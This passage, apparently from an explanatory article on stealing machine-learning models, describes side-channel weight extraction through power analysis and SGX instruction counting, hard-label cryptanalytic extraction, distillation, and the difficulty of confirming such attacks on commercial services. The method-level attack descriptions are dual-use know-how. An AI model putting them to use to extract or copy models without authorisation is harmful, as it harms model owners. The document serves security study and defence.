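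An attacker who has the device can also measure the processor while it runs the network. Many companies now put models in cameras, drones and cars, whose owners may be the attackers. The 2019 attack by Batina and colleagues revealed a small network's architecture as well as its weights. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, which Batina co-wrote, examines whether such methods could recover a complete modern network.

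The usual method, correlation power analysis, comes from attacks on encryption. A processor computes a neuron's weighted sum one product at a time, and its power use depends on how many bits change at each step. For each guess at a weight, the attacker predicts the number of changed bits for many known inputs and compares the predictions with the measured power use, which the correct guess should match best.

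Rounding makes this harder for neural networks than for ciphers. In 16-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just above 8 are about 0.008 apart. If the running sum is 8 and the next input is 0.01, weights of 0.1 and 0.3 would add 0.001 and 0.003. Both sums round back to 8, so the attacker cannot tell the two weights apart from this measurement. Depth also makes it harder, because the values inside a network tend to vary less in deeper layers, which leaves the attacker with fewer distinct cases to compare. Using real images instead of random inputs helps somewhat.

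In a simulation without measurement noise, an ideal attacker can recover an AES encryption key from fewer than ten measurements, or traces, but exactly recovering even a simple network can take more than 150,000. Matching the original's accuracy took far fewer traces for some networks, with 5,000 for a network with eight layers and 20,000 for the 11-layer VGG-11, but 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million traces.

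Other attacks combine hardware measurements with queries. In *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2024), the attacker uses measurements on a microcontroller to divide the network into linear parts, then computes the weights from labels.

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) attacks networks inside an SGX enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor, without measuring equipment. It counts the instructions the processor executes while computing an activation function. The attack recovered the first layer of a network with two inputs and hidden layers of four and eight sigmoid neurons. Customers of a remote service normally can't count these instructions or take physical measurements.

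### Copying abilities without copying the function

A competitor can acquire a model's abilities through distillation without learning its weights or width. Distillation can use ordinary answers to ordinary questions, so restricting the logit bias does not prevent it. A student model can be useful even if its answers often differ from the teacher's, so a successful distilled product would be poor evidence that anyone had copied the original model closely.

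The 2024 post says that stealing or distilling a model was generally no cheaper than training one. The paper does not settle whether attacks on weights add much to the threat from distillation.

### What outsiders can learn from a deployed model

Even a successful attack on a commercial model is hard to confirm without the owner's help. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues could be certain of the five widths only because OpenAI checked them. A provider could also deceive an attacker by adding extra columns to W and feeding them random noise. In a test, the researchers used this method to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768.

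The lack of a published attack on a service is weak evidence that the service is safe. The last-layer method existed for three years before its inventors saw that it worked on commercial models, and they tested only models whose owner had given permission. Providers can change a service at any time, so a result from January 2024 may not hold for the same company's models today.

It is also hard to determine why a distilled copy of a deployed model disagrees with the original. An outsider who distils a commercial model cannot retrain it with another seed, inspect its training data or start a student near its weights, because these tests require access to the model's training.
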